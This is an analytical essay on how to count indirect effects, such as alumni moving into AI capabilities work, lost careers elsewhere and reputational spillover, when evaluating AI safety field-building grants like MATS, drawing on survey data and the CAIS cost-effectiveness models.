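# Accounting for indirect effects when evaluating AI safety field-building grants

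## What field-building grants pay for and what else they cause

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some people in the field do technical research, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and others work on law and policy. Field-building, which funders often call capacity-building, aims to increase the number, skill or organisation of these people rather than do their work directly. It includes fellowships, courses, student groups, shared offices and conferences, and philanthropists fund much of it through grants.

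The AI safety field is small enough for a handful of programmes to reshape it. Around 1,100 people (in full-time equivalents) worked at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and the like. These are rough estimates based on organisations' websites and guesses about staff numbers, and they are probably low because they miss academics who do safety research under another name.

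### The programmes

MATS is a twelve-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London. It pays each fellow $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides a computing budget. Fellows do research under a mentor, who may well work at an AI company, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supply mentors. They can then apply for a further six to twelve months, and more than 80% of applicants get it. MATS counts 631 alumni, a large number compared with a field of 1,100 people.

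An online course requires a much smaller commitment. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each unit, a participant reads and writes for two or three hours, then joins about eight others for a video discussion led by an expert. BlueDot Impact reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million. The course is also a recruiting channel, because staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers.

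University groups reach people earlier. In MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), students meet in small sections once a week for eight weeks to read about where AI is heading and how it might go wrong, with no homework. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, a 2026 appeal for students who might start more. Kairos, founded in 2024, funds and mentors student organisers, and also runs workshops and a large research training programme.

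Constellation is a shared office and research centre in Berkeley. People who work on AI safety, or are trying to, take desks there and talk over lunch. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* advertises access to more than 300 weekly visitors. The centre also runs fellowships and helps new organisations start. When Open Philanthropy (2023) gave $3 million towards the office, staff from roughly 20 organisations used it, as did some of Open Philanthropy's own staff.

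### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who works on the team. The team funds MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several university groups. It gave away about $14 million per staff member that year, which must limit the time anyone can spend considering the side effects of a single grant.

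Other funders are much smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund has made over 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, less than a quarter of what Bergal's team gave in one year. It is closing, and EA Funds, which housed it, is launching a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team and about $1 million to start with. The new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000 to people starting something, and it accepts that most of these will achieve little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026 on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of its grants go towards reducing existential risk from AI, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes. Manifund, an online platform, gives budgets to individuals who know the field and lets them pick the projects. One of them had $250,000 for a year.

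EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. She thinks much of the early spending would go to making the arrival of advanced AI go well. If she is even roughly right, field-building programmes will grow several times over, and their unintended effects will grow with them.

Bergal justifies spending money on recruiting and training instead of research with what people in the field call the multiplier argument. If a researcher spends a few weeks persuading an equally talented friend to make a career in AI safety, she nearly doubles her own lifetime contribution. The argument depends on people's career choices being open to influence, and Bergal has some evidence that they are. In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely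 to. Asked to name, unprompted, the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% listed a programme or organisation that her team funded, and 25% listed a university group.

Bergal is open about the survey's weaknesses. The team found respondents partly through the organisations it was assessing, and respondents knew which funder was asking. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. Respondents who call a programme an influence also may not know what they would have done without it. Still, the finding is believable. If these programmes do steer careers, they steer them into whatever jobs the participants end up in, including jobs that no safety funder would have chosen to pay for.

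### Direct effects, indirect effects and the counterfactual

The direct effect of a grant is the result the funder is paying for. For field-building, this is usually more or better AI safety work by the participants. An indirect effect is any other consequence, good or bad, intended or not. Indirect effects can be large and can happen quickly. For example, if a fellow starts building more powerful AI right after leaving a safety fellowship, that is an indirect effect of the grant.

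Much of the worry about field-building concerns capabilities work, which is work whose main result is more powerful AI systems. The clearest example is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Plenty of other work is harder to classify. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make the model safer, but it also makes the model easier to sell.

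A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Counting only this difference reduces the credit due to grants in many success stories. Julian Hazell, who was then making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important to him, but that he would probably have found his way into the work eventually without them. Catherine Brewer, a colleague of his there, guessed that having people around her at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. If that was the only difference, the Oxford group's funders could claim credit for six months of her work rather than her whole career.

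An evaluator who discounts a grant's benefits for what would have happened anyway has to discount its harms in the same way, and vice versa. For example, if a machine-learning graduate attends a safety fellowship and then joins an AI company, but was going to join one anyway, the fellowship is not responsible for that move.

### One participant, from application to job

Ruth, an invented participant, builds statistical models of disease outbreaks for a public health institute. She went to an AI safety reading group as a doctoral student and later took an online course. Now she applies to the experimental research track at MATS. The application includes two long answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. She passes this stage, takes a coding test that lasts most of an afternoon, and ranks the research streams she would like to join. Mentors interview her and rank the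 applicants. Based on both sets of rankings, she is matched with a researcher at a large AI company. She completes the twelve weeks and an extension, and the company then offers her a post on its safety team.

If Ruth would otherwise have stayed at the institute, and if her research is any good, her safety work is the direct effect. The first indirect effects come from the job itself. Her team may spend half its time making the company's product more dependable for customers. Two years on, she may transfer to the group that trains the next model, because the problems are interesting and her friends work there. By MATS's own count, most of its alumni stay in safety or security work, but the count doesn't show what "safety" covers at a company that is also racing to build advanced AI. People also disagree about whether supplying staff to these companies is good or bad. Bergal lists Anthropic's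 safety teams among the larger organisations doing AI safety work, while a commenter on her post hoped that recent recruitment would bring the AI companies few new employees, and called that "a plus not a minus".

The employer also gains. By the time the company commits to a salary, a charity has found Ruth, tested her, housed her and paid her a stipend of $19,200, and her future colleague has watched her work for months. This lowers the company's hiring costs. The company may also gain legitimation, an increase in standing that comes from its association with safety work. A respected safety team can make it more attractive to the next recruit and more credible to officials. These effects are not necessarily bad. A funder might be glad to see Ruth's company strengthened if it is more careful than its rivals, but that judgement about the companies needs a supporting argument.

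Ruth will also bring in other people. She mentors a fellow of her own, gives a talk to her old reading group, and tells two former colleagues that the field is hiring. This is the multiplier again, one generation later, and it can be seen in real careers. Ryan Kidd helped to run a group at the University of Queensland for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. He then went through the pilot round of MATS and now directs the programme. Gabriel Wu joined a weekly discussion in a Harvard dining hall, later ran the university's AI safety group, and now does alignment research at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing company Apollo Research, said in a MATS announcement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. Each new recruit's job, employer and abandoned career matter too. If some share of one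 cohort drifts into capabilities work, some share of the people they recruit probably will as well, and a model that covers only the first cohort leaves them out. A larger number of newcomers also changes the community they join, for instance which workplaces it considers respectable.

Meanwhile the institute has lost its outbreak modeller. One reader asked Bergal whether she had factored in what people give up. The reader had met dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI whatever their experience. The replies were that AI safety needs many kinds of skill, that it does not suit everyone, and that two doctors with public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. That may well be true, but it leaves out what public health lost. How much is lost depends on the career. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, nearly took a full-time offer from the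 trading firm Jane Street, and few people will think the world is worse off with one fewer trader. Ruth's case is different, unless the institute can replace her with somebody almost as good, in which case the counterfactual reduces this loss too.

The last effect in Ruth's story is easy to miss because it doesn't require her to do anything. She is now one of the AI safety people, and many outsiders also associate her with effective altruism, through which much of the field arrived before 2023. When someone prominent in effective altruism disgraces himself, as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did by misusing his customers' money, officials and journalists may trust her a little less. If Ruth behaves badly, she may also damage the reputations of the fellowship and its funder, because they backed her.

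### Number, words or silence

An evaluator who notices one of these effects can quantify it, describe it in words, or leave it out. Suppose she credits the fellowship with ten units of value for a year of Ruth's research that would not otherwise have happened, and judges that public health lost three units in that year. If she subtracts that loss, the year has a net value of seven units. A reader who thinks three is far too low can substitute eight and see that the grant still comes out ahead by two units.

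If she writes instead that participants sometimes leave valuable work elsewhere, the total stays at ten, because an effect described only in words counts as zero in the arithmetic, the same as an effect nobody thought of. The description is still useful, because readers learn from it what to ask about, and an evaluator may properly let an effect she cannot measure sway her decision. But readers can't tell from it how large she thinks the effect is, or how large it would have to be before she turned the grant down.

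Bergal's appendix on harm describes indirect effects without estimating their size. She says capacity-building can do damage by misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or empowering individuals who make things worse. She calls these effects "real and material" but judges that the good has probably outweighed them substantially, even counting Bankman-Fried. She adds that a full defence is not the purpose of her post. Her examples include neither capabilities work by alumni nor the careers that people leave behind. It is unclear whether she weighed those two effects and found them minor, or counts them among the arguments she says she has heard but will not go into.

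## What existing cost-effectiveness estimates count

Bergal describes harm without quantifying it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs its own field-building programmes, published a set of quantitative cost-effectiveness models in July 2023. One of them, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, compares four programmes for students. It is now dated, because CAIS had already discontinued one of the four programmes when the model came out and the field has more than doubled in size since 2022. But CAIS described its method in enough detail to show which parts of the model could include an indirect effect and which could not.

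### How the 2023 model turns students into research years

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for a machine-learning researcher. She is at her most productive, she is working today, and her topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models hold up against inputs designed to trick them. The modellers convert all other research into this unit with a chain of multipliers:

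QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral covers the sixty years after the programme starts. "Role" is a weight for the job a participant ends up in: 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. Most students never get such a job, so the model multiplies each weight by the chance of reaching it. That chance depends on whether the student pursues safety seriously, gets into a top PhD programme and finds a post at a strong institution.

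Ability and relevance are exchange rates. CAIS would give up ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular input), so trojans research has a relevance of 10. CAIS assigns a relevance of zero to research it thinks has little to do with safety.

The modellers do this calculation with and without the programme, then multiply the difference by the number of participants to get the programme's benefit. They divide that benefit by the programme's cost to get QARYs per million dollars.

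The simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work for 58 years from graduation to retirement. With the programme they all study adversarial robustness, and without it they study something irrelevant to safety. Without discounting, each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and none without it. The programme therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

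Estimates for real programmes take more steps. One programme paid stipends to undergraduates who had found places on safety research projects, at a total cost of $50,000. At 1.16 QARYs per student, it would produce 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students. More realistic job prospects and role weights raise the estimate to 130 QARYs. Adjusting for ability and relevance raises it to 900, almost entirely because of relevance, since these students are of roughly average ability. Allowing for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the time discount then reduces it to 17 QARYs, or 340 per million dollars.

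The other three programmes scored lower. A student group at a top university scored 140 per million dollars. MLSS, the summer course that CAIS had discontinued, scored 19, and the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students with a budget of $9 million, scored 4.7.

For comparison, the modellers also estimated that paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for one year would be worth 84 QARYs, or about 170 per million dollars. One year of work can be worth 84 because they assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average and the topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, then reduced the result slightly for discounting and productivity. One reader of the published code reported that every ability setting was 1 and asked where the ten came from.

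The estimates depend heavily on the discount rate for future research. CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, so research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much. It applies this discount because it thinks new research topics tend to grow exponentially and the first few people have an outsized influence on where a topic goes. At that rate, a research year in 2026 is worth about half of one in 2023. Using the 2023 figures for a programme running today requires at least that correction.

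CAIS acknowledges that the inputs are rough. Most were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", and the organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss theirs. Reasonable people who disagree about which research is relevant could reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The other assumptions that the modellers varied mostly changed the results by less than a factor of about three.

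### Which effects have a term

CAIS's framework "focuses on benefits for technical AI safety research exclusively". It therefore leaves out the benefits of policy and advocacy work, which employs almost half of the people in the field. If Ruth had used her fellowship to become a government adviser on AI, the estimate would include no benefit from it.

| Effect of the programme | Place in the model |
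|---|---|
| Participant would have done safety research anyway | Subtracted, through the sum without the programme |
| Participant leaves AI | Chance of still working in AI |
| Participant drifts to less relevant research | Relevance falls |
| Participant does capabilities work | Zero relevance at worst, so no harm |
| Participant recruits or trains others | No term of its own |
| An AI company gains staff or standing | None |
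| Another field loses the participant | None |
| The community changes, or a scandal spreads | None |

The estimates may already count some of the effects in the row on recruiting. The case for the 20% discount is partly that early researchers shape what later ones do, which is an indirect effect. The weight of 10 for professors may also reflect the students they train, though CAIS doesn't explain it that way. An evaluator who added a separate term for recruitment would have to check for double counting.

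The row on capabilities work matters most here. The arithmetic allows a negative relevance, but zero is the lowest value CAIS mentions. Someone who moves from safety to pretraining still works in AI, so she doesn't count as having left. Instead, her relevance falls to zero, and the investment in her counts as wasted.

In the simple example, suppose the programme leads one of the ten undergraduates into capabilities work, and a year of that work does as much harm as a year of safety research does good. The other nine produce 10.44 QARYs and her contribution is −1.16, so the total is 9.28 instead of 11.6. If a year of her work did nine times as much harm as a year of theirs did good, the total would be zero.

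Leaving out harm can also make a programme look worse than it is. Suppose all ten students would have gone into capabilities work without the programme. On the same assumption, each would have done 1.16 QARYs of harm. The programme prevents that harm, so its benefit doubles to 23.2 QARYs. A funder therefore needs to know what the students would otherwise have done to tell whether the omission makes the programme look better or worse. The CAIS model probably overstates the benefit of a programme that recruits physicists, and may understate the benefit of one that recruits people already on their way to an AI company.

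CAIS warns that its models may miss "interactions between programs, threshold effects, and diffuse effects". Most of the table's empty rows fit that description. In this framework, small effects spread over many people can still add up to an enormous total. CAIS also modelled a social event at a machine-learning conference, which cost $5,200. It estimated the benefit at 150 QARYs, almost nine times that of the stipends, because many of the guests were professors and CAIS assumed that each would shift their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. By the same reasoning, an equally small shift away from safety should do as much harm. The model doesn't include this possibility, although some guests may have left thinking that AI safety people were cranks.

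### Most grants get no calculation

CAIS was comparing whole programmes. Grantmakers deciding on a single application rarely work in this much detail. In 2023, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that he and his colleagues wrote out a back-of-the-envelope calculation for 5 to 20% of grants. Each manager chose whether to do one.

There is little point in repeating a calculation for each application, because the fund tends to give the same manager similar applications and the result would barely change. One manager had done back-of-the-envelope calculations for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers and community-building projects, and then applied rough rules to individual cases. Another mostly compared applications with a grant that was only just worth making. If an applicant wanted $60,000 and the just-worthwhile grant cost $20,000, he would ask whether he would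 rather fund this project or three grants like that one.

A manager can take any side effect into account in a comparison like that, for example by rating a project lower if they think it might embarrass the field. But nobody else can see whether they did so, or how much it affected the rating. And if they reuse a rule from an earlier back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC), they also leave out whatever that BOTEC left out.

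### What the Coefficient surveys asked

Coefficient Giving has relied on a different kind of evidence: people's reports about their own careers. In 2020, when it was still called Open Philanthropy (Open Phil), staff members Eli Rose and Claire Zabel surveyed people with promising careers in what they called longtermist priority work. This mostly meant work on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community.

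Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers to recommend people for their survey, which was not open to volunteers. Advisers were to recommend someone only if they would rather lose a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation than see that person barred from the field. They also had to rate the person's prospects more highly than they had in mid-2017. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, even with a $200 reward.

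Advisers then gave each respondent a confidential score for how much good their career was likely to do. Influences on people with higher scores counted for more in the weighted results. Open Phil acknowledges that these scores were guesses and that it would give some people meaningfully different scores if it scored them again.

Unlike the CAIS model, the 2020 survey allowed for harm. Respondents rated how much 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places had helped or hindered them in having a positive impact. Help scored 1, 3 or 10 points, and hindrance scored minus 1, minus 3 or minus 10. The instructions asked for criticism even if it was only a gut feeling. Rose reports that negative answers made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34, and that dropping those answers would have changed little.

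This is some evidence that the programmes seldom damaged respondents' careers, but it is very little evidence about damage to anyone else. Respondents were asked whether something had hindered their own positive impact, and a person who believes her work is good will not report that a fellowship led her into harmful work. OpenAI, for example, did very well on the weighted measures because advisers gave its employees high scores and the employees tended to credit it with increasing their impact. Someone who thinks that OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would count many of those points as negative.

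In the second survey, conducted in 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named a funded programme among their main influences. The respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, as well as people early in their careers who seemed promising.

That 60% is easy to overinterpret, because it includes every respondent who named a funded programme in even one of up to four answers. If everybody gave four answers, funded programmes could have made up as little as 15% of the answers, and the rest could have been parents, partners, books and innate curiosity. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the three most common programme answers were university groups (82 people), 80,000 Hours (66) and the effective altruism movement's conferences (38), a total of 186 mentions out of a possible 1,316.

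Few people named the programmes that receive much of the money today. Six named MATS, and five named the online version of a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. The answers are old, so these low counts don't reflect badly on either programme. But the 60% therefore supports university groups and careers advice far better than it supports a Berkeley fellowship in 2026.

People's accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable. Rose looked closely at 50 of the replies from 2020. About a fifth of those respondents named one organisation, piece of writing or meeting place among the top influences on their lives, then ranked a different one above it when they saw a list. Open Philanthropy came first or second among the influences when it was listed, but thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents had to name influences themselves. The 60% figure is more believable because it comes from unprompted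 answers.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide for people considering this kind of work, nevertheless cites the survey as evidence that field-building succeeds. 80,000 Hours is one of the funded programmes, and a fifth of the respondents had named it. It is harder to tell how much the surveys changed Coefficient's own grants. Rose said the 2020 report included no updates on grantmaking policy.

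### The multiplier argument

Bergal uses the surveys to support the multiplier argument, which she says has two premises. The first concerns how good the recruiter's own research would have been, and the second is that people as talented as the recruiter can be persuaded. The surveys bear only on the second. For the first, Bergal says she has no rigorous method of comparison and offers her intuitions and those of some colleagues.

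Suppose a researcher with forty working years ahead of her spends ten weeks trying to recruit an equally able friend, with a one-in-twenty chance of success. She gives up about a fifth of a year of her own research and gains, on average, two years of his. This tenfold return makes the argument attractive even to people who think recruitment usually fails.

The same multiplication applies to everything else the friend causes. If his side effects cancel half of the good he does, the return falls to fivefold, which is still excellent. If they outweigh the good, every successful recruitment makes things worse, and a programme that changes more careers does more damage. Showing that field-building changes careers settles only the size of its effect, and whether that effect is good or bad depends on what the recruits do.

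The argument also assumes that the recruit has a long career. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied to a similar worry that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. A good part of the argument therefore still holds, but a recruit who is useful for three years is worth much less than one who is useful for forty, while the fixed costs of recruiting him and any early side effects are the same.

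### Who is missing from the surveys

If a student group brings ten people into AI safety and puts off five others who would otherwise have joined, the net gain is five. A survey of people in the field can find all ten, and some of them will name the group. It will miss the other five, who are now doctors or consultants, because no adviser recommends them and no safety organisation has their addresses, so the group's record shows ten people gained and none lost.

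Both surveys have this weakness because of how they found people. In 2023 the team drew some respondents from field-building organisations. In 2020 the advisers picked people who had done well, and Open Phil notes that it tended not to survey people who had been involved early without doing anything impressive. Among those invited, people who didn't reply were more likely to be on the edges of the funder's social network.

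The criteria also excluded most people who had left the field. A promising student who attended a workshop, burned out and left would not have qualified. Some alumni who had gone to AI companies did, because the 2023 survey included company staff whom the team regarded as doing valuable work on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. A pretraining engineer with no interest in those risks would not have qualified, even if a safety fellowship had launched his career.

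The high response rate in 2020 doesn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from who was invited. It would be better to start with student groups' attendance lists from several years ago and try to reach everyone on them. Alumni surveys such as MATS's come closer to this because they start with who took part, but they still miss anyone who was put off before applying.

The accounting can include a funder's benefits without its harms. In the 2023 results, seven people listed "FTXF", evidently the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's exchange, among their top four influences. Their careers count as successes, but the sample did not include the customers who lost money or the officials who stopped trusting the field.

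### A model with a term for backfiring

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model that allows for the possibility that a project causes harm. It compares charitable projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. The user enters a range for each uncertain quantity instead of a single number. The software draws values from those ranges 150,000 times and calculates a result for each draw.

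In each draw, the model also picks at random whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires. A success gets the project's full value, a failure gets zero, and a backfire gets a negative value. In some simulated futures, then, an extinction-risk project causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Rethink Priorities simulates these outcomes separately instead of taking a flat percentage off the benefit, so a user can see how often the project leaves the world worse off as well as its average effect.

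The default settings for a large project on misaligned AI gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. If there was an effect, it was good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, and a bad effect was 30% as large as a good one. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 19 would help and 8 would do harm. At that size, the harms reduce the expected benefit by about 13%. If they were as large as the benefits, the reduction would be 43%, and if they were more than about 2.3 times as large, the project's expected harm would exceed its expected benefit. Anyone can change these placeholder values, but users have to make some assumption about harm.

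The model is a poor fit for field-building in other ways. It uses a single probability of backfiring for every way a project can go wrong, so it can't separate the risk of a scandal from the risk that an alumnus builds more powerful AI. It also draws each quantity independently, although in a fellowship some of them are surely correlated. For example, the participants who would make the best safety researchers would probably also make the best capabilities researchers. Rethink Priorities warns that such correlations could reverse the model's results, and that leaving out considerations that lower the value of some outcomes makes the results too optimistic.

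A harm term is easy to add to the CAIS figures. The table below subtracts an invented 0.1 QARYs per participant to represent all harmful side effects combined. Each number of participants is the published QARY total divided by 1.16 QARYs per participant.

| Programme | Participants (approx.) | QARYs | QARYs per $1M | QARYs per $1M after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 24 | 17 | 340 | 290 |
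| Student group | 155 | 50 | 140 | 99 |
| MLSS summer course | 55 | 6.4 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 112 | 43 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The same small harm per person reduces the value of the stipends by about a seventh and eliminates nearly all the value of the summer course, which then ranks below Atlas. The course is more sensitive because it changed its students' later research very little, producing only about 0.12 QARYs per student. If it also did that much harm per student, it would not be worth running even if it were free. This break-even value is about 0.7 QARYs per person for the stipends.

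## Where alumni of AI safety programmes go to work

The 0.1 QARYs of harm per participant in that table was a made-up number. To replace it, an evaluator has to find out how many participants go on to do capabilities work and decide how much harm each of them does. Several programmes have published information relevant to the first question. The share in capabilities work ranges from about 1% to about 11%, depending on who counted and what they counted, and most of the figures concern MATS.

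### One person out of 72

In 2024, MATS published an analysis of a survey of its alumni. The survey received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of those who replied, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, meaning research on giving AI systems the right goals or containing systems that might have the wrong ones. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Only 1.4% said they were working on capabilities.

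But 1.4% of 72 is one person, so a second such answer would have doubled the figure. MATS also added an erratum about alumni on pretraining teams. Someone on such a team could be doing alignment research, for instance testing whether different training text makes a model less deceptive, and could honestly describe the job as alignment or pretraining work. With a count of one, the result depends on how a couple of people in that position describe their jobs.

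The other 85 or so alumni, who didn't reply, matter more. If none of them worked on capabilities, the true share among all alumni was 0.6%. It was about 3% if 5% of them did, 6% if 10% did, and about 11% if 20% did. An alumnus who has left safety for a pretraining job has less reason to fill in a form from MATS, and may find the question awkward. But people also ignore surveys because they are busy, so a rate of 20% among those who didn't reply would be surprising. A rate of 5 to 10% seems quite possible, which would put the true share in 2024 at 3 to 6%.

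The roughly 21 independent researchers are another source of uncertainty, because many people do independent research between a fellowship and a job. One person recalled hearing MATS participants say, perhaps as a joke, that they would have to work in capabilities if they couldn't get safety jobs. If four of the 21 eventually went to work in capabilities, the number of respondents working there would rise from one in 72 to five in 72, or 7%. Leaving independent researchers out gives about three people in capabilities for every hundred in safety jobs, instead of about two.

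### What MATS has said since

When it advertised its ninth programme in autumn 2025, MATS claimed that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It gave no sample size, method or definition. A few months later, when advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS gave a figure of about 80% for its alumni in general.

The cut-off matters because about three-quarters of fellows stay on for the programme's extension, during which MATS pays them to do safety research. Counting them as alumni working in safety would raise the percentage without showing where they will work once that funding ends. Neither advertisement gives a figure for capabilities work, and it is unclear what the remaining 20% do.

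MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The summary of *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a 2026 analysis of 106 of those replies, puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50 to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. Its table gives higher figures, from 83% to 100%, so the summary and the table must use different definitions. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. Nearly a third of the 106 were also from the two latest cohorts and had had very little time to move into other work. It is therefore safest to treat the survey's figures as an upper bound.

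The least favourable figure also comes from inside MATS. A 2026 forum comment written from the programme's point of view, based on data that tracked careers over time, put the ratio of alumni in safety roles to alumni in capabilities roles at 8 to 1. At that ratio, capabilities roles account for 11% of the alumni in either kind of role. If 80% of all alumni work in safety, 10% work in capabilities, or about 45 of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by the start of 2026. The 2024 survey implied a ratio of 56 to 1, which on the same assumption would mean about six fellows in capabilities work.

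### Other programmes

The broadest count covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. In 2025, one researcher went through their profiles by hand, using AI tools to help extract the data, and judged which fellows were working in AI safety. The share he found was similar to the one MATS claims. When a reader asked how many worked for the companies building the most advanced systems, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. He did this quickly and without a formal definition, and he asked readers to treat his results as a rough guide.

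The 4.5% presumably includes any lawyers, recruiters and policy staff at those companies, and it leaves out people who build more powerful AI at smaller firms, so it does not measure how many alumni work on capabilities. It also averages over very different programmes. GovAI and Talos train people for policy work and Tarbell trains journalists, and few of their alumni could get a pretraining job. Only about 300 of the fellows came from the mostly technical programmes, MATS, Apart and PIBBS. If all 30 of the company staff came from those three, they would make up 10% of those programmes' fellows, close to what the 8-to-1 ratio implies.

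ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research, surveyed all 26 participants on the last day of its eighth run in June 2026. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up, six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one was heading for work where AI safety meets biosecurity. Nobody reported going into capabilities work. But the survey recorded intentions, and participants answered it while surrounded by other AI safety people. ARENA also looks for applicants likely to pursue safety rather than general AI development, "despite teaching skills applicable to both". For example, participants spend one day building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. A follow-up survey two years later would be much more informative.

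The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do four months of research under the company's staff. Over 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined it full-time to work on AI safety. According to one of Anthropic's job advertisements, over 40% of fellows received job offers, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25 to 50%. These figures are consistent with most fellows accepting their offers, but they don't show how many joined Anthropic for work other than safety or went to another AI company.

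| Count | People covered | When | In safety work | In capabilities work, or the nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni analysis | 72 of about 157 | 2024 | 78%, including 29% independent | 1.4% |
| MATS advertisement | Alumni from before 2025; sample not given | Autumn 2025 | 80%, including security | Not given |
| MATS advertisement | Alumni in general; sample not given | Winter 2025–26 | About 80%, including security | Not given |
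| *Where do MATS alumni go?* | 106 survey respondents | Third quarter of 2025 | 50–80% or more | Not given |
| Forum comment from MATS | Not given | 2026 | 8 for every 1 in capabilities | About 10–11% |
| Profiles from nine programmes | 647 | 2025 | Similar to MATS | 4.5% at leading AI companies, outside safety teams |
| ARENA | 26 | Last day of course, June 2026 | 6 with jobs, 19 seeking or planning to seek them | None |
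| Anthropic fellows | Past cohorts; over 200 fellows in all | 2026 | Over 35% at Anthropic | Not given |

The gap between 1.4% and 11% probably has several causes. The later MATS figure comes from following people over time, so it may include alumni who didn't answer the 2024 survey. Alumni have also had more time to change jobs, and some who were independent researchers in 2024 must have found employers by now. MATS staff may also have categorised the jobs, whereas in 2024 alumni described their own.

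A shortage of safety jobs is a less obvious explanation. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. But he also said that hiring managers have money and vacancies but find few good enough candidates, and that many people who retrain don't get hired. Those who just miss out on a safety job may still be very employable elsewhere in AI.

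For a technical fellowship, a guess of 5 to 10% a few years after graduation fits this evidence better than 1.4%. The 8-to-1 ratio comes from a single sentence about unpublished data, but the people who reported it would presumably have preferred a more favourable number, and the nine-programme dataset is compatible with it. For a policy fellowship, the share is probably much lower.

### Which jobs count as capabilities work

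All of these figures depend on how alumni are classified. Ruth, the invented outbreak modeller who joined a company's safety team after MATS, would be counted under AI companies if alumni were classified by employer. She would be counted under safety if they were classified by team or by their own survey answers. If her team spends half its time making the product more dependable for customers, a count by task would split her between safety and product work. If she then transfers to the group that trains the next model but keeps working on its honesty, a count by team would move her to capabilities, though her own survey answer may not change.

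Counting by result is harder still. Kidd said on the same podcast that "all safety work is capabilities work", and his main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. Researchers developed the technique to steer models, but it also helped to make ChatGPT possible. Kidd is undecided about whether this work sped up AI unnecessarily. He thinks someone else would have done it before long, and that the models it made possible have since been essential for safety research.

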